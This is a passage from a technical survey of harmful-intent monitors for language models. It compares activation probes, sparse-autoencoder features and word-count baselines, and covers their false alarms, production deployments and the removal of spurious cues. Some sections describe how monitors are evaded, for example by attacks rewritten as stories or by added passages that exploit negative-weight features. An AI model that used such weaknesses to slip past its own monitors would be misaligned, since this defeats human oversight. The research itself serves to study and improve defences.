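Four text-only baselines were run on the same test. Three were logistic regressions on counts weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to items found in most prompts. The one using single words had an AUROC of 0.679, the one that added pairs of neighbouring words had 0.680, and the one using sequences of three to five characters had 0.728. The fourth used only the length of the prompt and scored 0.508. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. They beat the best baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and they beat it in every group for every model.

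These probes must have used something beyond word counts, but not necessarily harm. A word counter treats "neighbour" and "aunt" as unrelated, whereas a language model's activations encode that both are people. A probe could therefore learn to flag violent verbs near words for people, and this rule would generalize to new words even though it ignores intent.

Tsatsos then tested the same kind of probe, trained on all of XSTest, on prompts from other sources. These were 1,319 hard benign prompts and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The OR-Bench AUROC in the table measures how well the probe separates the toxic prompts from the hard benign ones. The last three columns give the share of prompts flagged at the probe's default threshold, an estimated 50% chance of harm.

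| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Hard benign flagged | Alpaca flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

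The margin over the text-only baseline shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty ranges of the two classifiers overlap. The probes flagged roughly a third of the hard benign prompts but almost none of the ordinary instructions, so they respond partly to the appearance of harm. A developer who used only Alpaca as the harmless test set would have missed this, because every probe separated the toxic prompts from Alpaca with an AUROC of at least 0.944. Some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes in OR-Bench, since its labels come from its own moderation process and not from an independent judgement of harm.

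The threshold did not carry over to OR-Bench either. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Tsatsos mainly wanted to see whether a probe still works after a developer trains the base model further. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the chat version of its base model and to a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on XSTest and fell by no more than 0.015 on OR-Bench. At the default threshold, however, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the hard benign prompts on the DeepSeek-trained versions, a rise in false alarms that a developer who checked only AUROC would miss.

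### Probes built for production

Commercial services report much lower false-alarm rates, but their traffic contains few harmless prompts that sound alarming. The lowest false-positive rate Tsatsos found on such prompts was 29%. If they make up 1% of harmless prompts, a monitor that flags 29% of them and no other harmless prompts has an overall false-positive rate of 0.29%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's probe for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is a linear probe on the activations of all layers together. Language models generate the training conversations from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A larger classifier gives each conversation a probability of harm, and the probe learns to reproduce that probability.

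Two details of the training bear on word cues. The probe gives each token a score $z_t$, and training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If one alarming word scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each, the average is $(8-30)/16 \approx -1.4$, which is below a threshold of zero. Max-pooling would have kept the 8. The loss also gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, so it heavily penalizes confident false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that both changes made jailbreaks less successful, but they do not report each change's separate effect on false alarms.

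Averaging protects better against an isolated word than against a passage full of technical terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares this kind of probe with several others on individual conversations. In some harmless conversations, specialist vocabulary caused the existing probes to classify them as harmful, while the paper's own method classified them correctly. In others, such as a discussion of game strategy, most of the probes failed. These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

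In Anthropic's full system, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language-model classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did not affect users, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the full system would have refused 0.05%. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. A two-stage system without a probe had a refusal rate of 0.036%, so the probe does not account for the lower refusal rate.

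Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and two language-model classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. At that setting, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, though they give no figure. This is the closest they come to a test on hard benign requests. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. This suggests the probe responds to partly different evidence, which is useful in a combined system even if some of that evidence is misleading.

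In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included ordinary traffic, attack prompts labelled by security experts, and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One example asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. The test set contained different hard negatives, so it directly tested how the probes handle harmless prompts with alarming content.

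The probe selected for further study flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives and 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the same prompts, flagged 14.1% and 0.3%. Both missed 8.6% of short attacks, so the probe raised fewer false alarms on the short hard negatives without missing more short attacks. When another model had rewritten the attacks as part of a story, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini missed 21%. This would be expected if the probe relies on the usual wording of attacks, although the rewriting also changes style and length.

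Kramár and colleagues' design gave little weight to false alarms on hard negatives. The validation data they used to set thresholds contained no hard negatives, and their overall error score weights false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as those on hard negatives. They also did not include a word-count baseline, so it is unclear how much of the result word counts alone could achieve.

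*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a more recent probe, trained on labels for separate chunks of a conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. It also stopped flagging when the model refused to help. This suggests that the probe responds to more than the subject of the conversation, but it may be responding to the characteristic wording of refusals.

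### How much depends on the training data

Comparing probes from different studies cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) varied both. The test used pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate, such as adapting malware for an attack and analysing it for an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. The original probes were trained on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and their direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations. The table gives results for the main set of 70 pairs.

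| Classifier | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probes | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.70–0.86 |
| Logistic-regression probes | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.80–0.89 |
| Logistic and non-linear probes | other matched pairs | 0.98–0.995 |
| Word counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.54 |
| Word counts | other matched pairs | 0.96 |

Changing the type of probe helped a little, but changing the data helped much more. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the probes trained on matched pairs covered only three of the five models and used activations from a different position. The word counter improved even more than the probes, so the harmful and legitimate requests must still differ in vocabulary. The probes' high scores after matched training therefore don't prove that they detect intent.

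Switching to more flexible probes mostly replaced false alarms with missed harmful prompts. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful prompts, the mean-difference probes flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests. More flexible probes trained on the same data flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful prompts.

Schwarz's results also show that a low flag rate on XSTest does not rule out reliance on word cues. The mean-difference probes flagged at most 1.2% of its safe prompts, far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found, but even the word counter flagged only 4.8%. A classifier learns cues only for words in its training data, and 100 harmful requests may have contained few of XSTest's alarming words.

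*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison for a related task. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an e-mail or web page so that an AI agent will follow it. In the usual training data, injections appear at predictable moments and in distinctive formatting. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example: the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.

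Changing the training data while keeping the same classifier reduced median false alarms across six models from 59% to 17% on injection-free conversations and from 95% to 11% on harmless notices. Replacing the standard probe with that classifier, without changing the data, had reduced them only from 80% to 59% and from 98% to 95%. The data change also reduced a text-only filter's false alarms on the notices from 81% to 4%. The cues here were position and formatting, so the figures apply to alarming words only by analogy.

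Training data therefore explains most of the reliance on surface cues in these two studies, and neither activations nor a more flexible classifier protects against a cue that matches the labels. The choice between activations and word counts still matters when the data makes the cue unreliable. On XSTest, Tsatsos gave probes and word-count classifiers the same balanced prompts, and the probes did much better because activations contain information that word counts lack.

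Matched data works best against the cues it covers. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes still flagged 33% of harmless instructions addressed to human readers, which their training data lacked, and 49% of harmless notices in the formatting of other attacks. In applications the probes had not seen, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 89% for the same classifier without the added examples.

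## Direct comparisons of feature monitors and trained probes

Because training data matters, a comparison between a feature monitor and a dense probe is fair only if both learn from the same examples. Several teams have run such comparisons since 2024. Dense probes usually detected harmful intent more accurately, especially in unfamiliar prompts. Feature monitors did better in some tests, mostly where they could use every token of a text or where the test data was in a different language or format than the training data.

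Many of the feature monitors in these tests are k-sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to $k$ features. Researchers hoped that a small $k$ would make the classifier use relevant concepts and not accidental patterns.

### Harmful intent in Gemma

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected this to give features an advantage on unfamiliar data. They tested the idea on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench and everyday instructions from Alpaca.

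Two changes made the task harder. Some harmful requests had jailbreak text added, and these still counted as harmful whether or not the model complied. Other prompts kept the words of a request but asked for something innocuous, such as the number of words in the request. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including AdvBench and OR-Bench. The test also used different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, such as repeating a request in capitals or listing synonyms for its key words.

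The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD test. No single feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on the OOD test. This gap may be partly because the SAEs were trained on web text rather than real chats. Training them further on chats closed about half of the gap.

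The dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 shows that it did not rely on alarming words alone. Suppose a share $h$ of the harmless test prompts are innocuous tasks with alarming text. A classifier that responded only to alarming words would score these prompts the same as the harmful ones, so its AUROC could be at most $1 - h/2$. A score of 0.999 would require $h$ to be at most 0.2%, or fewer than eight prompts even if all 3,850 test prompts were harmless. The real share must be larger, since the researchers added such prompts on purpose. However, most of these prompts ask for some operation on a text, so the probe may have learned to recognise that kind of request.

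The result is also hard to reconcile with Tsatsos's probes, which separated toxic from hard benign prompts in OR-Bench with an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.84, although those probes used base models and different training data. Smith and colleagues give one score for their whole OOD test, so it is unclear how well their probe did on the OR-Bench prompts. They had also inspected features to find formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, and removed some of them. This probably helped the dense probe, which could otherwise have learned the same differences.

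### Many datasets, and stronger baselines

Features may do unusually badly on a single task, so Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 two-class datasets. The datasets range from toxic comments and hate speech to more obscure problems, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

They simulated a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. The developer first chooses among five classifiers trained on raw activations at the last token: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The simulation then adds k-sparse probes that use 16 or 128 features from Gemma-2-9B to the options. If the features add anything useful, the average test score should rise.

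With plenty of balanced training data, the average test score fell slightly when the developer could also choose a k-sparse probe. The developer chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, but a better validation score did not always mean a better test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions in which features might help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were also wrong in the last condition, they compared a k-sparse probe directly with logistic regression there. Features gave no improvement on average in any of these conditions. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

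Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly higher probing accuracy, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity may be a poor guide to usefulness. They also report that their own results favouring features tended to disappear once they found a stronger baseline.

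### How much of the advantage comes from pooling

A sparse feature has roughly the same meaning at every token, so its highest value across a text shows whether whatever it represents appeared anywhere in that text. A single entry of a raw activation vector usually has no such consistent meaning. Max-pooling raw activations takes the highest value of each entry separately, so it combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed.

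For example, suppose a probe subtracts a vector's second entry from its first, and two tokens have the vectors $(3, -1)$ and $(-2, 2)$. The probe gives them scores of 4 and −4. The max-pooled vector is $(3, 2)$, which scores only 1, so pooling loses most of the strong signal at the first token.

According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this weakness affected the baseline in the bioweapons experiment by Bricken and colleagues, who max-pooled both the features and the raw activations. A fairer baseline is an attention probe, which learns where to look as well as what to look for. Its score for a text is

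$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}},$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight $a_t$ each token gets, and the learned vector $v$ determines what counts as evidence for the class.

At the last token, k-sparse probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 of the datasets, max-pooling over all tokens raised their share of wins to 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines also included an attention probe on the raw activations. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that used only the last token.

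*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reported better results for features. The study, conducted at OpenAI, used activations from GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 features. Its data included factual answers, film reviews and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. A classifier using 1,000 max-pooled features generally beat a dense probe at the last token. With enough training data, a classifier using 10 features was competitive at detecting harassment.

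Max-pooling the raw activations made the dense probe worse, as expected. But Tillman and Mossing did not run an attention probe, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain over a better baseline. Sparsity seems to have contributed little, because they got equally good results when they pooled the encoder's values before the step that sets weak ones to zero. This suggests that the benefit came from pooling along the dictionary's directions, which an SAE supplies even if most of its features aren't zero.

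Pooling can also hurt performance. On film reviews with little training data, max-pooled features did worse than a last-token probe, perhaps because the last token already contained most of the information and the other tokens mainly added noise. The method that generally needed the least training data used no dictionary features. It appended a question about the monitored category to each passage and probed the last token, which takes extra computation for each passage.

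### New languages, formats and sources

Features do best in tests that change the form of the text. Bricken and colleagues reported the 0.96 to 0.90 lead for features on bioweapons prompts written in languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They also describe a student's harmless question about the effects of pneumonia. The dense probe's label changed when the question was written in text-message spelling ("wat r da long-term complicatns"), but the feature classifier still labeled it harmless.

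That example is close to a test of word cues, because the wording changes while the meaning stays the same, but it is only one example. The SAE was also trained mostly on biology text so that it would learn detailed biology features, an advantage unavailable to many developers. When both methods used Claude 3 Sonnet, the dense probe did slightly better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

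Tillman and Mossing found the opposite for a change of language. They trained classifiers on English moderation passages and tested them on passages in other languages. Max-pooled features transferred worse than a dense probe with the same accuracy in English. The methods performed more alike when the change was between single messages and conversations. Their SAE had no extra training on moderation data, which may be one reason their result differs from the bioweapons result.

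A feature that responds to a phrase in only one language could also cause such a failure. In one test by Kantamneni and colleagues, classifiers had to recognise sentences that mention a living room. One feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one. Its automatic label describes mentions of living rooms or parlours, without reference to language. In their eight tests with changed prompts, which also included altered names and unusual grammar, features often transferred worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

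Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, studied toxicity in five languages with Google's Gemma 2 models. They summed each feature's activation over all the tokens of a text, set each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the values for all the features. This classifier had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a dense probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for a small set of selected features.

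Training on English alone and testing on other languages lowered the feature classifier's F1 by 15% to 20%. These figures also make the ranking look more stable than it is. Small sets of selected features had a higher F1 than the full set when averaged over layers and language pairs, and their scores varied less. The dense probe again used only the last token, while the feature classifier used the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they converted pooled features to zeros and ones on their own datasets.

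Gallifant and colleagues included a text-only baseline, which most of these comparisons lack. Classifiers trained on features often beat one trained on word counts, so the features carried information that word counts did not, at least on ordinary test data. But like a word count, their representation records which features appeared somewhere in a text and not how they relate to one another. If "kill" and "computer process" activate separate features, the classifier has to learn from examples that the second changes what the first implies.

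Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the strongest result for features outside research datasets. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the classifiers had to learn from synthetic messages but work on real ones. The classifiers labelled each token separately, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

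On real messages, classifiers using sparse features found more of the personal data than classifiers using raw activations, including attention probes. Poor pooling cannot explain this result, because the task requires a prediction for every token. Goodfire suggests that one reason may be a larger change from synthetic to real data than in earlier studies. Other possible reasons are the smaller dictionary, the token-level task, and the large amount of Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Sparse features did not have this advantage on English-only data.

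Goodfire sells interpretability methods to companies and so has a commercial interest in this outcome. However, it also reports that a smaller text model, fine-tuned for the task, matched the feature classifier at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and did better when partial matches counted. The study also provides little evidence about detecting harm, because the form of an e-mail address is good evidence of what it is, but the word "kill" does not by itself show what someone intends.

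### Jailbreaks, and a score below chance

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) compared eight detection methods on six datasets in a benchmark called SAEGuardBench. Classifiers using sparse features performed worse than dense probes on all four models.

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, sparse features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | 0.237 |
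| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.051 |

Rahman reports that the gap remained with other layers, wider dictionaries and non-linear classifiers. These gaps are much larger than those in most other studies. The largest is for Llama-3.1-8B, where the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.477. That is slightly worse than guessing, and reversing every score would raise it only to 0.523, so its scores gave almost no useful information about the test prompts.

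Sparse features from this model probably contain some information about jailbreaks. Kantamneni and colleagues got useful classifiers from features of the same model on a wide range of tasks, and so did Goodfire with its own SAE. One possible explanation is a mismatch between the SAE and the activations. An SAE works badly on activations that come from a different layer or version of the model than those it was trained on, or that have a different scale. Another possible explanation is a failed cue, since a feature associated with harm in the training prompts may have been associated with harmlessness in the test prompts. This can push a score below 0.5.

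Two measurements would help to tell these explanations apart: reconstruction error on the prompts, which a mismatch would make unusually large, and accuracy on data like the training set, which would remain high if a cue had failed. Until both are measured, the 0.391 result is better evidence about one setup than about sparse features in general. The perfect score for raw activations on Llama-3.3-70B also calls for caution, because it suggests that the two classes differ in some obvious way, which may not be harm.

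### Information lost in reconstruction

Rahman blames the SAE training objective, which rewards low reconstruction error and so favours directions along which activations vary a lot. A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when activations vary very little along it.

Suppose that harmful prompts have a value of 0.1 along one direction and harmless prompts a value of −0.1, while everything else in the activations has a total variance of 1. If the classes are equally common, the harm direction has a variance of 0.01, so an SAE that drops it loses only about 1% of the total variance. In the simplified model by Ma and colleagues, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ sets any component below 0.2 to zero, including this one. A dense probe on the raw activations can still classify every prompt correctly by giving the direction a large weight, but a probe on the reconstruction can do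 no better than chance.

Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training dense probes on the reconstructed activations $\hat{x}$. On familiar prompts, AUROC fell by only about 0.002. On the OOD test it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the one that had further training on chats. The limit on the number of features cannot explain this loss, because a probe with weights $w$ on the reconstruction computes

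$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,(w \cdot W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i),$$

which is a weighted sum of every feature in the dictionary. The weights are not completely free, however, since they all depend on $w$. A classifier that set each one separately might recover some of the loss.

The evidence from the residual, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, is harder to interpret. Rahman analysed the directions related to safety and found that one accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% in the residual. This is consistent with SAEs discarding information about harm. Combining features with raw activations recovered 88% to 106% of the dense probe's performance, but this is weak evidence because the combined classifier could have relied on the raw activations alone.

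Bricken and colleagues also found that adding the residual to the features closed the gap where the features had done worse. To their surprise, a classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as one trained on the features or the raw activations. They suspect that the sparsity penalty makes features weaker than they should be, leaving a trace of each one in the residual. If so, finding information about harm in the residual does not prove that the features lack it.

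### When harm is not a short list of features

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error might give poor k-sparse probes. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence. The language model may not represent it that way, or the labels may depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the labelling rules. They note that the dense probe's success on new data would be surprising in the second case.

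A reader of their post suggested a variation on this idea, in which the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that nearly matches the benchmark's. A feature could represent that concept perfectly and still make mistakes on the benchmark. Such a feature would be more useful for predicting what the model will do than for applying someone else's definition of harm.

Another possible cause is the dictionary, which may lack some of the relevant concepts or contain only blurred versions of them. A sparse classifier then has to approximate those concepts with whatever features it has. The choice of layer can make this worse. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post objected that they had tested every task at the same layer. A concept might have a clean feature at one layer and only scattered traces at another, and a dense probe can combine such traces more easily than a classifier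 with a few features. Someone who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference.

The most important explanation for word cues is that the dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, so limiting the number of features would not favour the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that several of these causes operate together, but their experiments do not show how much each contributes.

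### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. The decision led to a public exchange between Neel Nanda, who co-authored both the DeepMind work and the 113-dataset study, and Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic.

Nanda described three early hopes for SAEs, which were that they would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. Nanda thought the probing experiments tested the last two, because a complete and crisp set of concepts should have worked better. Marks disagreed, arguing that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly. Marks thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. On this view,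 a negative result shows a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where Marks saw no strong reason to expect it to help.

Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of priorities, along with other failed applications and known defects of SAEs. But if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with features that came close to the dense probe. A large gap suggests that the features miss the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

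Nanda and Marks disagree about what a perfect SAE would achieve, and the experiment with reconstructed activations partly resolves this. A perfect SAE would have no reconstruction error, so a dense probe would do equally well on the original and reconstructed activations. The loss of 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts is therefore a defect of these SAEs, which supports Nanda. But Marks is right that a k-sparse probe could still underperform with a perfect SAE, because keeping only $k$ features also discards information.

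Marks also described a fairer test of interpretability, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may use. A k-sparse probe uses no such understanding, because its selection rule ignores the features' labels.

### Accuracy does not measure reliance on words

A gap in AUROC does not show which of two monitors relies more on words, because the gap also depends on the wording of the test prompts. The word-only monitor from the four-prompt example has an AUROC equal to the share of prompts in each class with the expected wording. A monitor of intent with an AUROC of 0.90 whatever the wording would score 0.08 lower than the word-only monitor if 98% of the prompts in each class had the expected wording, but 0.40 higher if only half did.

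Translation does not fully separate wording from harm either. A classifier that depends on English words will fail on Korean prompts, so the result by Bricken and colleagues is evidence against dependence on English spelling. But Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same word in many languages. A monitor built on such features could respond to "anthrax" in both English and Korean, pass a translation test, and still flag a harmless question about the history of anthrax. The multilingual tests by Tillman and Mossing and by Gallifant and colleagues have the same limitation. The French sentences about living rooms do show a feature that depends on wording, but they are not about harm.

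Smith and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because their innocuous tasks repeat the text of harmful requests. Their k-sparse probes did worse on the OOD test, but a single AUROC does not show which prompts caused the drop. If the probes flagged harmless requests to put an alarming sentence into capitals, they relied on its words. If they missed unfamiliar jailbreaks, the cause could be something else, such as a missing feature. Separate error rates for the two kinds of prompt would show which happened.

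## Using features to find and remove a spurious cue

A feature monitor that is slightly less accurate than a dense probe could still be the better choice if developers can read its features, spot a spurious cue and remove it. Several teams have found spurious cues by reading features. It is less clear that features are a good way to remove these cues, because a much simpler method did about as well in the main experiment.

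### Cues that researchers found by reading features

Bricken and colleagues found such a cue in their bioweapons classifier by looking at the prompts that activated its most important features. One feature responded to instructions about formatting academic publications, and its large negative weight made a "harmless" verdict more likely. Formatting has nothing to do with whether a question about pathogens is dangerous, but the feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless.

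The researchers then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. It did worse on those three datasets, but no worse on two other synthetic ones or on prompts written by people. The feature had therefore helped only on data with the same quirk. A developer who judged the repair by accuracy on the first three datasets would have reversed it.

Bricken and colleagues also took 300 harmful prompts and added short passages of the kind that activated the feature. Both the feature classifier and a dense probe then classified almost all of the altered prompts as harmless. For comparison, the researchers tried passages chosen by inspecting the dense probe's largest weights, and these changed few verdicts on either classifier. The dense probe had therefore learned the formatting cue too, but inspecting its largest weights did not reveal it.

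A negative weight makes this kind of attack easy because logistic regression adds up the evidence. Suppose the evidence in a harmful prompt totals 3, a 95% probability of harm. If an added passage activates a feature with weight −2 at strength 3, the total falls to −3 and the probability to 5%, although the request is the same. A monitor with only positive weights, such as NExT-Guard, is not vulnerable to this particular attack. Readable features also help attackers, since anyone who can inspect them can look for the ones with negative weights. Bricken and colleagues demonstrated the cue but do not report whether the retrained classifier resisted the added passages.

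Smith and colleagues found a simpler cue while preparing their comparison of probes on Gemma. One of the features that best separated the harmful HarmBench requests from the harmless Alpaca prompts responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a classifier could do well by treating questions as harmless. Most prompts in the harmful training sets of Wang and colleagues were questions, so there the same cue would have indicated a harmful prompt.

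Smith and colleagues standardised the formatting before training their final probes. They were unsure whether they would ever have noticed the problem using only dense probes, without reading the data by hand. They also point out that the features can come from a different model than the one the developer wants to monitor. The fault is in the prompts, so any model with a good public SAE can help find it.

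Features can also reveal links that don't involve labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyzes 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of the language model Tulu 3. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with features for hope in the answers, because answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When the researchers tested the model itself, some coding prompts also triggered the phrase, particularly multi-part problems that involved a character. A developer is unlikely to suspect a cue like this in advance.

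### Finding the same cues without features

Dense probes can expose some of these faults too. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that ChatGPT's texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop and people's texts in a space. When they ran an ordinary dense probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the highest-scoring tokens were also punctuation, so the probe would have led them to the same fault.

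This method treats the probe's direction as a single feature. Templeton and colleagues had no success with it, but they made their probes from only a few examples, so the method may need probes trained on more data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a dense probe combines everything it has learned into one score, and that its top tokens may reveal only the strongest cue, whereas a sparse classifier lists many cues separately.

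In one test, the task was to recognise grammatical sentences, but about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 were wrong, according to the majority vote of three language models. On wrongly labelled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels much more often than a dense probe did. The probe had learned from the faulty labels, while the feature's direction came from training without labels. This could help where annotators misjudge a dialect, though Kantamneni and colleagues did not test this.

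A cue in the data is not always a cue in the classifier. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a data artefact as a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ for which

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y),$$

and notes that a trained classifier may rely on only some of the artefacts in its data. The question-mark feature revealed an artefact, because Smith and colleagues found it by comparing two datasets. The formatting experiment went further and showed reliance, since adding text changed the verdicts.

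### Removing a cue with SHIFT

The main removal experiment used SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and several collaborators introduced in 2024. The classifier had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession and still make no training errors. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

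The researchers first trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all tokens of a biography. They then used SAEs at many points in the model to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's output, and kept the 67 features with the largest estimated effects. They read texts that activated each feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to profession. They rejected 55, including features that promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero inside the model. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided biographies with those features still set to zero. They never used gender labels, or biographies of female professors and male nurses, for the repair.

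Scoring the classifier's predictions against both profession and gender shows which cue it used. The two labels agree for half of the test biographies. For the other half, a prediction can match only one of them, so the two accuracies add up to at most 150%. Before the repair, accuracy was 62% for profession and 87% for gender, so the classifier had mainly learned gender. After removal and retraining, accuracy was 93% for profession and 52% for gender, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

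In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs by replacing the human judge with a language model. They found that one TopK SAE at one layer could raise accuracy on profession from 59% to 90%, so the method does not need SAEs throughout the model.

They also found that training settings affected which cue the classifier learned. With large training batches on Gemma-2-2B, it hardly learned to use gender. With smaller batches it used both cues but still relied more on profession, so the researchers reversed the test and removed the features for profession, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%.

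### Deleting the words instead

The biographies may be too easy a test. A 2025 critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, reports that ten of the 55 features accounted for most of the effect. These ten came from the embedding, which turns each token into a vector without using context, so they can respond only to the token itself. The critique also describes a much simpler repair, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

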